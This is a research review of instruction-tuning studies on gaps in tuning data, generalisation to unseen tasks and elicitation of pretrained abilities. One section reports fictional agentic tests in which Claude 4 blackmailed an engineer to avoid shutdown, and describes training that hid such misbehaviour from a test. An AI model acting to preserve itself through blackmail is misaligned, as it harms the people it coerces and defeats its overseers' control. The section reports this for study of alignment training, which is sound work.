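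Adding the right number of examples doesn't always fill a gap. For the version in the last row of the table, Bai and colleagues took long texts from pretraining data and had a model write an instruction that each text might answer. The resulting dataset had the right number of examples and the right lengths, but it didn't help at all. Bai and colleagues think the texts were too messy and the instructions too unlike real requests.

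The same method had worked a year earlier for shorter pieces. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) found that few tasks in two large academic collections had English answers averaging more than 50 words: 7 of 1,762 in BIG-bench and 12 of 1,613 in Super-NaturalInstructions. They selected 15,000 passages from Wikipedia and from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and had GPT-3 write the instructions. They added about 12,700 other examples, including how-to guides and answers from question-and-answer sites. On kinds of writing absent from this training data, their models scored at least 35% higher than earlier instruction-tuned models, including FLAN-T5 and Alpaca, on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. One of their models has the same base model as Alpaca, so a better base can't explain its lead over Alpaca. The passages averaged only 291 words, so this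 success doesn't conflict with failure at several thousand words.

### Long writing without long examples

A developer can also raise the ceiling on answer length without examples of long answers. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning. For each request, another model estimated a suitable length range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer inside the range received the maximum length reward of 1. A shorter answer received its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words received 0.5. Two other rewards covered writing quality and format, with a penalty for repetition to stop the model from padding.

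Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on LongWriter-6k and shared ChatGPT conversations. They used Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses against other models into a single number. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 1,221, and the instruction-tuned model scored 964. When both started from a base model further pretrained on 30 billion tokens, mainly from books, reports and papers, the ratings were 1,447 and 971.

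The study is good evidence that long examples are not the only remedy, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the better one. The winning models wrote a plan before each answer, and without planning, reinforcement learning reached only 668, well below instruction tuning. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which the team had also built their reward for writing quality, so they may have trained the winning models towards that judge's preferences. Human readers tended to prefer the final model to two other leading models, but they did not compare it with the instruction-tuned versions. Although the method needs no example answers, the quality reward did need people's judgements of which answers were better.

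Many models still had difficulty with long writing on two later benchmarks. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (May 2026) tested requests for stories of up to 100,000 tokens. Most models did reasonably well below 10,000 tokens and fell short beyond that. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter version of LongWriter, which kept to the requested length throughout and did better than much stronger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result concerns length and the number of sections, not the quality of the stories. In *LongWeave* (2025), problems with length control made up only 12.4% of the errors. The quality of long outputs fell when the inputs were also long, which more long answers in the data would not obviously fix.

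*LARFT* (2026) explains missed length targets differently, arguing that models are bad at judging how long a text is. Training them to judge length also brought their own outputs closer to the requested length. This could explain why a model misses a target of 800 words, but not why the maximum output length in Bai and colleagues' experiment changed with the longest answer in the training data, so both problems may well exist.

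The old ceiling is a poor guide to current commercial models. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked OpenAI models for texts of 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's essays averaged about 36,000 characters, or roughly 300 English words per part, and GPT-5's averaged about 313,000 characters, or roughly 2,600 words per part. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the increase came from longer examples, reinforcement learning or something else.

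### Eight kinds of writing that T0 lacked

T0's training mixture consisted mostly of question answering, classification and other tasks with short answers. Summarisation was the main exception. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) tested T0 on eight tasks that were new to it, most of them open-ended writing, and then trained it on them one after another.

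The table shows scores for the 11-billion-parameter model. "Trained alone" is the score after training on that task only, which the team treated as an upper bound. "Final" is the score after training on all eight tasks in sequence. BERTScore compares a text with a reference by meaning as well as wording.

| Task | Measure | Start | Trained alone | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify a sentence | SARI, a simplification score | 37.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 |
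| Write a headline with a required word | Requirement met | 35.9% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| Write a haiku | Form, topic and overlap | 31.6 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| Answer COVID-19 questions from memory | BERTScore | 46.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Write a question that a text answers | BERTScore | 59.8 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| Reply with empathy | BERTScore | 49.7 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Explain a logical relation | BERTScore | 37.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
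| Tweet in a given person's style | BERTScore | 45.1 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

One example illustrates the low starting scores. The researchers gave T0 a sentence about a woman with a big grin and another that said she had been shot, and asked why the first did not imply the second. T0 answered "No". After further training, the model explained that a woman who had been shot could not be smiling. T0 had first treated the request for an explanation as a classification question, as one would expect from most of its original training.

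Training on new tasks can make a model worse at old ones. To prevent this, Scialom and colleagues used rehearsal, which means mixing a small sample of old training data into the new. If *D*ᵢ is the data for stage *i* and *r* is the share of old data kept, the model trains on

$$D_i^{\,r} = D_i \;\cup\; \bigcup_{j=1}^{i-1} r\,D_j$$

where *rD*ⱼ stands for a sample containing that share of *D*ⱼ. They first tried this with three of the tasks separately. With no rehearsal, the model learned each new task but lost most of its ability on tests that T0 had previously handled without specific training. At 0.25% its scores on those tests were almost stable, and at 1% they did not change. The amount of rehearsal made no difference to how well the model learned the new task.

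They therefore used 1% for the full sequence. At the end, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 98.0% of its upper-bound performance and the 11-billion-parameter model kept 99.8%. Training in the reverse order gave similar results. However, the 1% sample was large relative to the new tasks, which had at most 100,000 examples each. The team counted 100,000 examples for each of T0's 50 datasets, so 1% came to about 50,000.

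The gains don't depend on T0's earlier instruction tuning. The team trained T5, the model from which T0 was made, on the same sequence of tasks, and it learned the eight tasks about as well as T0 did. A network of the same size with no pretraining learned almost nothing. This suggests that developers can add a missing task to a pretrained model late and with little extra training. But the evidence consists of automatic scores on test examples that resemble the training examples, and the team did no human evaluation. Some of the improvement must come from the model learning each dataset's conventions, as happened with conversation summaries.

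### What customers asked for

Also in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models tuned on academic data, which lacked a whole set of request types. They found that GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 data did clearly worse than GPT-3 tuned on OpenAI's far smaller set of demonstrations. Both academic versions still did better than untuned GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

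Ouyang and colleagues scored the FLAN-trained model with their reward model during training, and the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so the amount of academic data was not the limit. They also used that score to choose the best version of the model for each academic dataset, so the comparison was not against a badly trained model.

The paper gives two reasons for the result: academic tasks don't match customers' requests, most of which asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and academic inputs are less varied than what customers type. The study doesn't separate these two reasons, and the style of the answers may also have contributed. OpenAI's contractors wrote the demonstrations with care for the people who would read them, while academic reference answers are often a single word or a sentence copied from a web page. A mixture with the right tasks might still have done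 worse if its answers were like that.

Ouyang and colleagues did not try filling the gap by adding open-ended requests to FLAN, but they suggested that the broadest model would train on both kinds of data. Later open mixtures such as Tulu 3 do combine FLAN with real users' conversations. LongForm, published a year after Ouyang and colleagues' study, comes closer to testing the idea. It added open-ended writing and beat models tuned on academic tasks, but most of those comparisons used different base models.

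### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their broad dataset consisted mainly of conversations that users had posted online, plus ChatGPT's answers from a research corpus and public chat servers.

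Paid raters judged about 70% of the best tuned model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the tuned model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before tuning. But adding more of this data did not improve scores on general knowledge, coding or factual questions, and sometimes lowered them.

The researchers then built a narrow dataset for one of the weak areas. Natural Questions is a test of short factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with answers, starting from ten questions in the test. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

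| Tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The targeted data closed more than half of the gap for the larger model, with far fewer examples than the broad dataset.

It is less clear what the models had been missing. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly. A model trained on chatty, paragraph-long answers could include the right name in its answer and still fail, while a model trained on 6,000 answers of a few words each would learn the format the test requires. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to tension between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. The experiment may therefore show a gap in the form of the answers at least as much as in factual knowledge. The researchers also argue that most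 knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning mainly helps a model use it.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also lists reasons to be cautious about its findings. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in its own training, and the researchers used simple methods to collect their data and tried only supervised training on ChatGPT's answers. Developers still use synthetic data despite the paper's pessimism about broad imitation. Tulu 3 in 2024 and SmolTalk in 2025 both relied on it heavily, but much of it targeted particular skills, the approach that worked on Natural Questions.

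### How well each case isolates the gap

Each study has at least one comparison that keeps the base model the same, so model size is not the main concern. The studies differ much more in how well they rule out data quality and quantity as other explanations for the weaker results.

Bai and colleagues' length experiment provides the strongest evidence, because all three training sets came from the same source and two were almost the same size. It is still uncertain whether length alone mattered, because removing long answers also removes the requests that led to them.

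The loss of coding ability in BLOOMZ-P3 has the next strongest evidence. BLOOMZ-P3 and BLOOMZ received the same amount of training, and the missing code data is the most plausible explanation for their different results on a coding test. But xP3, the data used to train BLOOMZ, also added translation and dozens of languages, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not test a version with everything except the code. Their explanation for BLOOMZ's short answers is less certain, because adding long tasks helped so little.

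Both datasets in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment contained ChatGPT's answers, and the model trained on the smaller one did better, so neither a better source nor more data can easily explain the result. I would place the experiment below BLOOMZ-P3 only because of the exact-match scoring.

Scialom and colleagues' study shows that training a model on missing tasks improves its performance on them, but it provides weaker evidence about how their absence had affected the model. They compared each model with itself before and after training, but not with a copy given the same amount of unrelated training. Each new task also came with thousands of examples very similar to the test, so large gains were likely whatever T0's original mixture had contained.

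OpenAI's comparison does the least to isolate the effect of a gap. The base model was the same, and the winning dataset was much smaller, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. But the datasets differed in their tasks, the variety of their requests and the quality of their answers. The result is a good reason to collect real requests, but it doesn't show which missing kind of request did the most damage.

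## Can a model do kinds of task its tuning data never contained?

No developer can write examples of everything users will ask for, so instruction tuning has to carry over to some requests that the data don't cover. To test whether it does, researchers remove a whole task family from the mixture, tune a model on the rest and measure how well it does on the missing family. Tuning often carries over to tasks with short answers, but less reliably to tasks that involve writing. The best-known experiments never removed summarisation, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

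### What counts as unseen

A test can be new to a model in several ways. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,991 tasks from eight earlier collections to tune Meta's OPT models, and tested the models at three levels of generalisation. The right-hand column applies these levels to summarisation.

| Level | What the tuning data leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | Only the test examples | Train on some SAMSum chats, test on others |
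| Partially supervised | The dataset, but not its family | Train on news summaries, test on SAMSum |
| Fully held out | The whole family | Train on no summaries, test on SAMSum |

Flan-T5-XXL scored high on SAMSum, which was fully supervised on this scale, and lower on DialogSum, which was partially supervised. Only fully held-out tasks can show how a model performs when a task family is missing from its tuning data.

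Task families overlap, so removing one takes some care. When Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed datasets about whether two sentences mean the same thing, since practice at that would have helped the model. Iyer and colleagues searched for shared text instead. They manually checked about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks with overlapping passages, and dropped one task from a pair if the overlap gave an unfair advantage.

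Researchers can't remove a task family from pretraining data as they can from tuning data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, points out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training examples for question answering. A held-out score therefore shows how well a model does a task that was missing from its tuning data, but the model may have seen many examples of that task during pretraining.

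### What FLAN could do without examples

Wei and colleagues found that FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. On 10 of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples. For each dataset, these counts use the FLAN prompt wording that did best on separate data. GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so a fairer comparison is with LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model. Tuning improved LaMDA-PT's scores on most datasets.

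The version of FLAN tuned without any translation data beat zero-shot GPT-3 on all six translation tests, although GPT-3 usually beat FLAN when given examples. FLAN translated into English better than out of it. Only about 10% of its pretraining text was in other languages, which probably limited how well it could translate.

Tuning helped much less on seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference in which the model has to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of them. Wei and colleagues argue that these tests already resemble pretraining, so an instruction adds little. It may even lower the score. T0 also did poorly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending, with a median score of 33.65%. When its developers removed the instruction from the prompt, the score rose to 57.93%. Removing the instruction made little difference on Winogrande, a test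 of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

Wei and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by holding out three families of tasks (inference, common sense, and questions answered from memory) and tuning on one to seven others. The average score on the held-out families rose as they added more, and was still rising at seven, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing. They added the families in order of size, so the number of families, the number of datasets and the kinds of task all changed together. They warn that the experiment can't show which family helped most. Siboni and Rostami prove that a rise like this can't justify adding every available task, because it shows only that the average addition helped.

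The benefit depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned five versions, with 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning clearly improved performance on unseen tasks in the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse in those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

That threshold doesn't hold for all models. T0 improved on unseen families at both 3 and 11 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues give two possible reasons. T0's base model had learned to fill in missing pieces of text, which may be better preparation than predicting the next token alone, and T0's prompts were more varied. The 11-billion-parameter T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about a sixteenth of the size. But all 11 involve choosing among given answers, and T0 was weak at open-ended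 writing, which its tuning data lacked.

### How many tasks are enough

Later studies replaced FLAN's 62 datasets with hundreds or thousands of tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types and held out 12 types for testing. Google made Flan-PaLM by tuning its 540-billion-parameter PaLM on another large collection, Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) then studied the same data using five sizes of T5. The table shows where the gains stopped in each study.

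| Collection | Model tuned | Range tested | Unseen tasks | Trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | LaMDA-PT | 1 to 7 families | Still rising at 7 | Not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | T5, 3 billion | Up to 757 tasks | Still rising at 757 | Not tested |
| Flan 2022 | T5, five sizes | 8 to 1,836 tasks | Still rising at 1,836, except in the smallest model | Best near 200, then lower |
| OPT-IML | OPT, 30 billion | 16 to 1,024 tasks | Rising | Flat |
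| OPT-IML | OPT, 30 billion | 4 to 93 families | Rising without examples in the prompt, mostly falling with them | Flat or slightly lower |

Performance on unseen tasks kept improving well after performance on trained tasks had stopped. But the gains became expensive. Wang and colleagues found that the score grew with the logarithm of the number of tasks *n*:

$$S(n)\approx a+b\log_2 n$$

Each doubling of the number of tuning tasks adds about the same number of points to the model's ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of matching words in the same order, allowing gaps. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with 757, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. The score levelled off at 64 examples per task, so adding more examples of the same tasks was no substitute for adding new tasks.

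Even when trained on all 757 tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on unseen English tasks, but T5 trained directly on 1,000 examples of each test task scored 74.3. If the larger model also gained 2.3 points with each doubling of the number of training tasks, it would need roughly 30,000 of them to reach 74.3.

The score of 62.0 also depended partly on the prompt, which contained a definition of the task and two worked examples. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3 when trained and tested with both, but 45.0 with the definition alone. Most users don't supply worked examples, so the lower score is closer to ordinary use.

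"Unseen" also has a looser meaning in the Flan 2022 study than in FLAN. Longpre and colleagues tested performance on unseen tasks mainly with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The training data contained no MMLU questions but plenty of other question answering. Iyer and colleagues classify MMLU as partially supervised. The steady improvement as training grew to 1,836 tasks is therefore good evidence about new datasets, but weaker evidence about task families missing from the training data.

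Longpre and colleagues caution against expecting further gains from adding tasks without attention to their variety and quality. Their own comparison supports this. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections and tested it on MMLU without examples. It scored 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions, which has more than 1,500 tasks, 41.4 with the original FLAN, which has 62, and 50.3 with Flan 2022. The collections also word their requests differently, so the number of tasks isn't the only thing that changed, but having more tasks clearly doesn't guarantee a higher score.

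Removing reversed tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, is a cleaner test of variety. When Longpre and colleagues removed them from Flan 2022, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8. Testing only on trained tasks would have missed the benefit of the reversed examples.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, found the same pattern in a fully controlled artificial setting, where models learned to apply rules for rewriting strings of characters. Once the training data contained enough different rules, even with very few examples of each, the models could apply new ones. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) speculates that a certain number of representative tasks may be enough, and that adding more would help little. None of these studies found such a number for large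 models on unseen tasks.

### The form of the answer

In OPT-IML, training on more than a thousand other tasks wasn't enough for a 30-billion-parameter model to do well on tests that ask for a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. Before Iyer and colleagues added any training data of this kind, the model scored about 3 on ROUGE-L with no examples in the prompt, and usually between 13 and 23 with five. The score of 3 may be so low partly because the model gave answers without any reasoning.

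Adding other reasoning datasets to the mixture raised the score on the held-out ones from 12.2 to 31.6 with five examples in the prompt. A 1% share of reasoning data gave the largest gains overall, and several unrelated task families also improved. Summaries kept improving at higher shares, up to 4%, the highest tested. A small amount of data in the missing form evidently helped more here than another few hundred tasks with short answers.

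Research on how models use instructions may explain part of this. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, retrained models on Super-NaturalInstructions with different parts of each task definition removed. Removing descriptions of the input made little difference. Removing the list of permitted answers lowered scores by about 16 points on classification tasks whose labels had not appeared in training, but had no effect on tasks with familiar labels.

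Definitions helped much less when the model had to write something. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 3-billion-parameter T5, which always had two worked examples in the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Classification | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Examples and full definition | 70.8 | 41.2 |

The definition of a new classification task can list every acceptable label, so a model trained on other tasks may learn the output format from the prompt. A definition can't list every acceptable summary, so when asked for one, the model may still have to rely on pretraining for what good writing looks like. FLAN's results fit this explanation. Wei and colleagues found examples in the prompt especially useful for translation and for turning structured data into sentences, where the possible answers are long and varied.

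### Fixed prompts and varied prompts

Some failures to generalise come from the wording of the training requests, even when the mixture includes the right task. When T0's developers trained with an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one, the median score rose on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, for example by reversing it, raised the median on 9 of the 11.

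Several earlier studies had concluded that instruction tuning makes models memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that this result came from training on one fixed prompt. They trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", but a new prompt at test time renamed them, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4.

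They also built a trick version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words, so a model that ignored the instruction would do well. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B solved the puzzle.

| Training data | Original commands | Numbered commands | Trick version | Larger grid, extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, moves only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
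| Varied commands, moves only | 91% | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 28% |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% |

With fixed commands and no reasoning, the model could still solve the puzzle, since it succeeded 93% of the time on the trick version. It had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. Replacing the command names with random words during training almost eliminated this problem.

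Varying the commands in the training data did not improve performance on harder puzzles. Performance improved when the training answers included written reasoning, and improved most when the data had both reasoning and varied commands. Results were similar for a card game that requires arithmetic. Varying the values of the face cards in training raised Qwen's success rate with a new value from 23% to 71%, but its success rate with five cards instead of four stayed near zero until the data included reasoning.

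Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary instruction tuning can match reinforcement learning if the data are good enough. Their evidence covers two games and two base models. They also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these same tests, so all the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect. The trick version is still convincing evidence that a model was ignoring the instruction, because it is hard to see why else it would do so well.

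A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single fixed instruction, and then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. Training on the fixed instruction reduced the variation by 54% to 71% in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but made no clear difference at 8 billion.

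The two findings are compatible. Choi's paraphrases all required the same judgement and the same two labels, so a model could ignore the wording and still answer correctly, whereas Lin and colleagues changed which answers were correct. Fixed prompts are therefore less of a problem for a model with one narrow task than for a general assistant. For instance, if every summarisation example in a mixture specifies three sentences, the model may keep writing three when a user asks for one.

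In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The training partly carried over to new classification tasks and, to their surprise, to summarisation. But the models sometimes failed to follow a completely different prompt about a kind of data they had seen in training. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training data reduced this problem.

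### Advice on ethics and behaviour under pressure

Developers also want good conduct to carry over to situations that their training data don't contain. Anthropic found after training Claude 4 that this didn't always happen. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent, reading emails and using tools, it sometimes did something wrong to protect itself or its goal. In one scenario, it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

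Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour mainly to missing data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models. The researchers think that in situations the data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

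The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test, so the team generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept the responses in which the model behaved well. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over three tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
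|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result from test-like cases while using about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. On Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which puts a model in many other situations, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, states that training on data close to the test did not improve results on the broader assessment.

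Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on test-like cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those cases. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore fix the behavior on that test while leaving most of the problem in place, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect it.

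The advice format explains only part of the improvement. After drafting each answer, the team had Claude rewrite it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, advice data reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. The test-like cases didn't go through the same rewriting, so they differ from the advice data in answer quality as well as in the kind of task. Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining why an action is right generalises better than showing the action. The drop from 15% to 3% on test-like cases supports this, since those two datasets differ mainly in their reasoning.

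Other data with little resemblance to the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical tuning data if they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

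These experiments mostly used two classes of Claude model and Anthropic's own tests. They also concern how a model chooses to act, which may carry over more easily than a skill it lacks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training models on long worked solutions improved their reasoning in other subjects but made them less safe. The improvement came late, after an initial dip, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't generalise.

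### Which gaps this leaves open

The evidence that models can do kinds of task missing from their tuning data is strongest for tasks whose answers are short or chosen from a list. FLAN and T0 both handled such tasks without being tuned on them. Tk-Instruct did so across a wider range of tasks, but performed well below a model trained on those tasks. Among tasks with longer answers, translation is the best example, though models had already learned much of that skill in pretraining. Models have done much worse when the missing data would have included examples of a new form of answer, such as written reasoning, or of a harder version of a familiar problem.

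Summarisation falls between these cases, because it needs a written answer but base models have read many summaries. FLAN and T0 trained on summaries, and OPT-IML's summarisation tests were all partially or fully supervised. In one set of OPT-IML runs, the model scored 18.1 on summarisation datasets it had not trained on and 31.3 on those it had, even though it had trained on plenty of other summaries. The gap is only a rough guide because the datasets differ. The closest fully held-out test is probably FLAN's test of turning structured data into sentences, which also requires the model to restate supplied facts. FLAN generally beat its untuned base model there, and improved further with examples in the prompt. A model with no summaries in its tuning data would probably produce a usable summary on request, but might not match the length, style or selection of facts that a developer wants.

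## Does a gap remove an ability or leave it unused?

If a model summarises badly because its tuning data held few summaries, it may have learned to summarise in pretraining, but the tuning data didn't bring that ability out. Or it may never have learned to summarise well, so developers would have to teach it. Researchers call tuning that brings out an existing ability "elicitation".

If tuning only elicits abilities the model already has, a few examples should close a gap, more should add little, and even examples of other tasks may help. If tuning teaches new abilities, performance should keep rising as developers add examples of the missing task. The evidence favours elicitation for following requests, for answer formats and for languages the model saw in pretraining. For difficult reasoning, the evidence that models need a lot of the right data is much stronger.

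### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of the elicitation view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

To test this, the team tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from question-and-answer forums, how-to guides and a forum for short fiction, and wrote 200 themselves. The last 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 writing tasks such as summarisation and paraphrasing.

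Paid raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and usually preferred it to that of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers also graded LIMA's answers to 20 requests unlike anything in its training data, and rated nine as excellent and four as failures.

LIMA's data contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and the model often handled such conversations badly. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it failed to do what the user asked within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, while failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but a 3% increase in the amount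 of data can hardly explain such a large change.

In preliminary tests, LIMA also had trouble with requests that specified the structure of an answer, such as summarising an article in bullet points. The researchers added six examples with structural requirements, including a product page with set headings. The model then wrote a good bullet-point summary and a marketing plan under five required headings, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. This is the closest LIMA comes to testing the effect of missing summarisation data, but the paper shows only two before-and-after comparisons and gives no scores. The data also already included writing tasks of this sort, so the gap was in the form of the answer.

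When the team tuned a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed about the same.

### Tuning without requests

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank. The training data didn't pair responses with requests, yet the tuned models followed requests fairly well.

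To explain this, the researchers checked whether a base model already gives the right response a higher probability than a response to some other request:

$$p_\theta(\text{right response} \mid \text{request}) > p_\theta(\text{other response} \mid \text{request})$$

Untuned Llama 2 gave the matching response to a request a higher probability than a mismatched one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary tuning. The base model could therefore match responses to requests, but it gave both responses a lower probability than text that was not an answer. Raising the probability of all answer-like text was enough for the model to produce the right answer.

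The team then tuned the models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each version to the same base model tuned normally on LIMA. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
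| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models tuned on poems or math problems could answer ordinary questions, and their answers showed only small traces of the training task. For example, the math-tuned model often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training data did. The exception was models tuned on chess, which wrote chess games whatever the request.

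Even a program with three rules and no training raised Llama 2's score to 24.4%. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, made it less likely to repeat words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Since the rules contain no information about recipes or biographies, the model's ability to write either must have come from pretraining.

These results make it unlikely that leaving out one task family would stop a model from attempting tasks in that family. The model might still do them poorly, since the models tuned on a single task lost most comparisons. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately added any.

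### Missing languages and long documents

Languages are a good test of elicitation because researchers can leave one out of the tuning data and then test the model on the same requests translated into it. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham, Herzig and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 English examples. Replacing 40 of those examples with translations into 11 other languages substantially improved performance in those languages.

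They repeated the experiment with six languages missing from the tuning data, including Hindi, Hebrew and Chinese. A few dozen examples in other languages improved performance in the missing ones too. With examples in three or four languages, the model did almost as well in a missing language as a model tuned entirely on that language.

*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) also found that two or three tuning languages were enough for four models pretrained mostly on English. The results were limited by how much of the target language each model's pretraining data included. Shaham and colleagues found no clear link between their results and the amount of pretraining data in a language, but they chose their main test languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. A model probably needs some minimum exposure to a language in pretraining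 before a few tuning examples can bring out its ability in that language.

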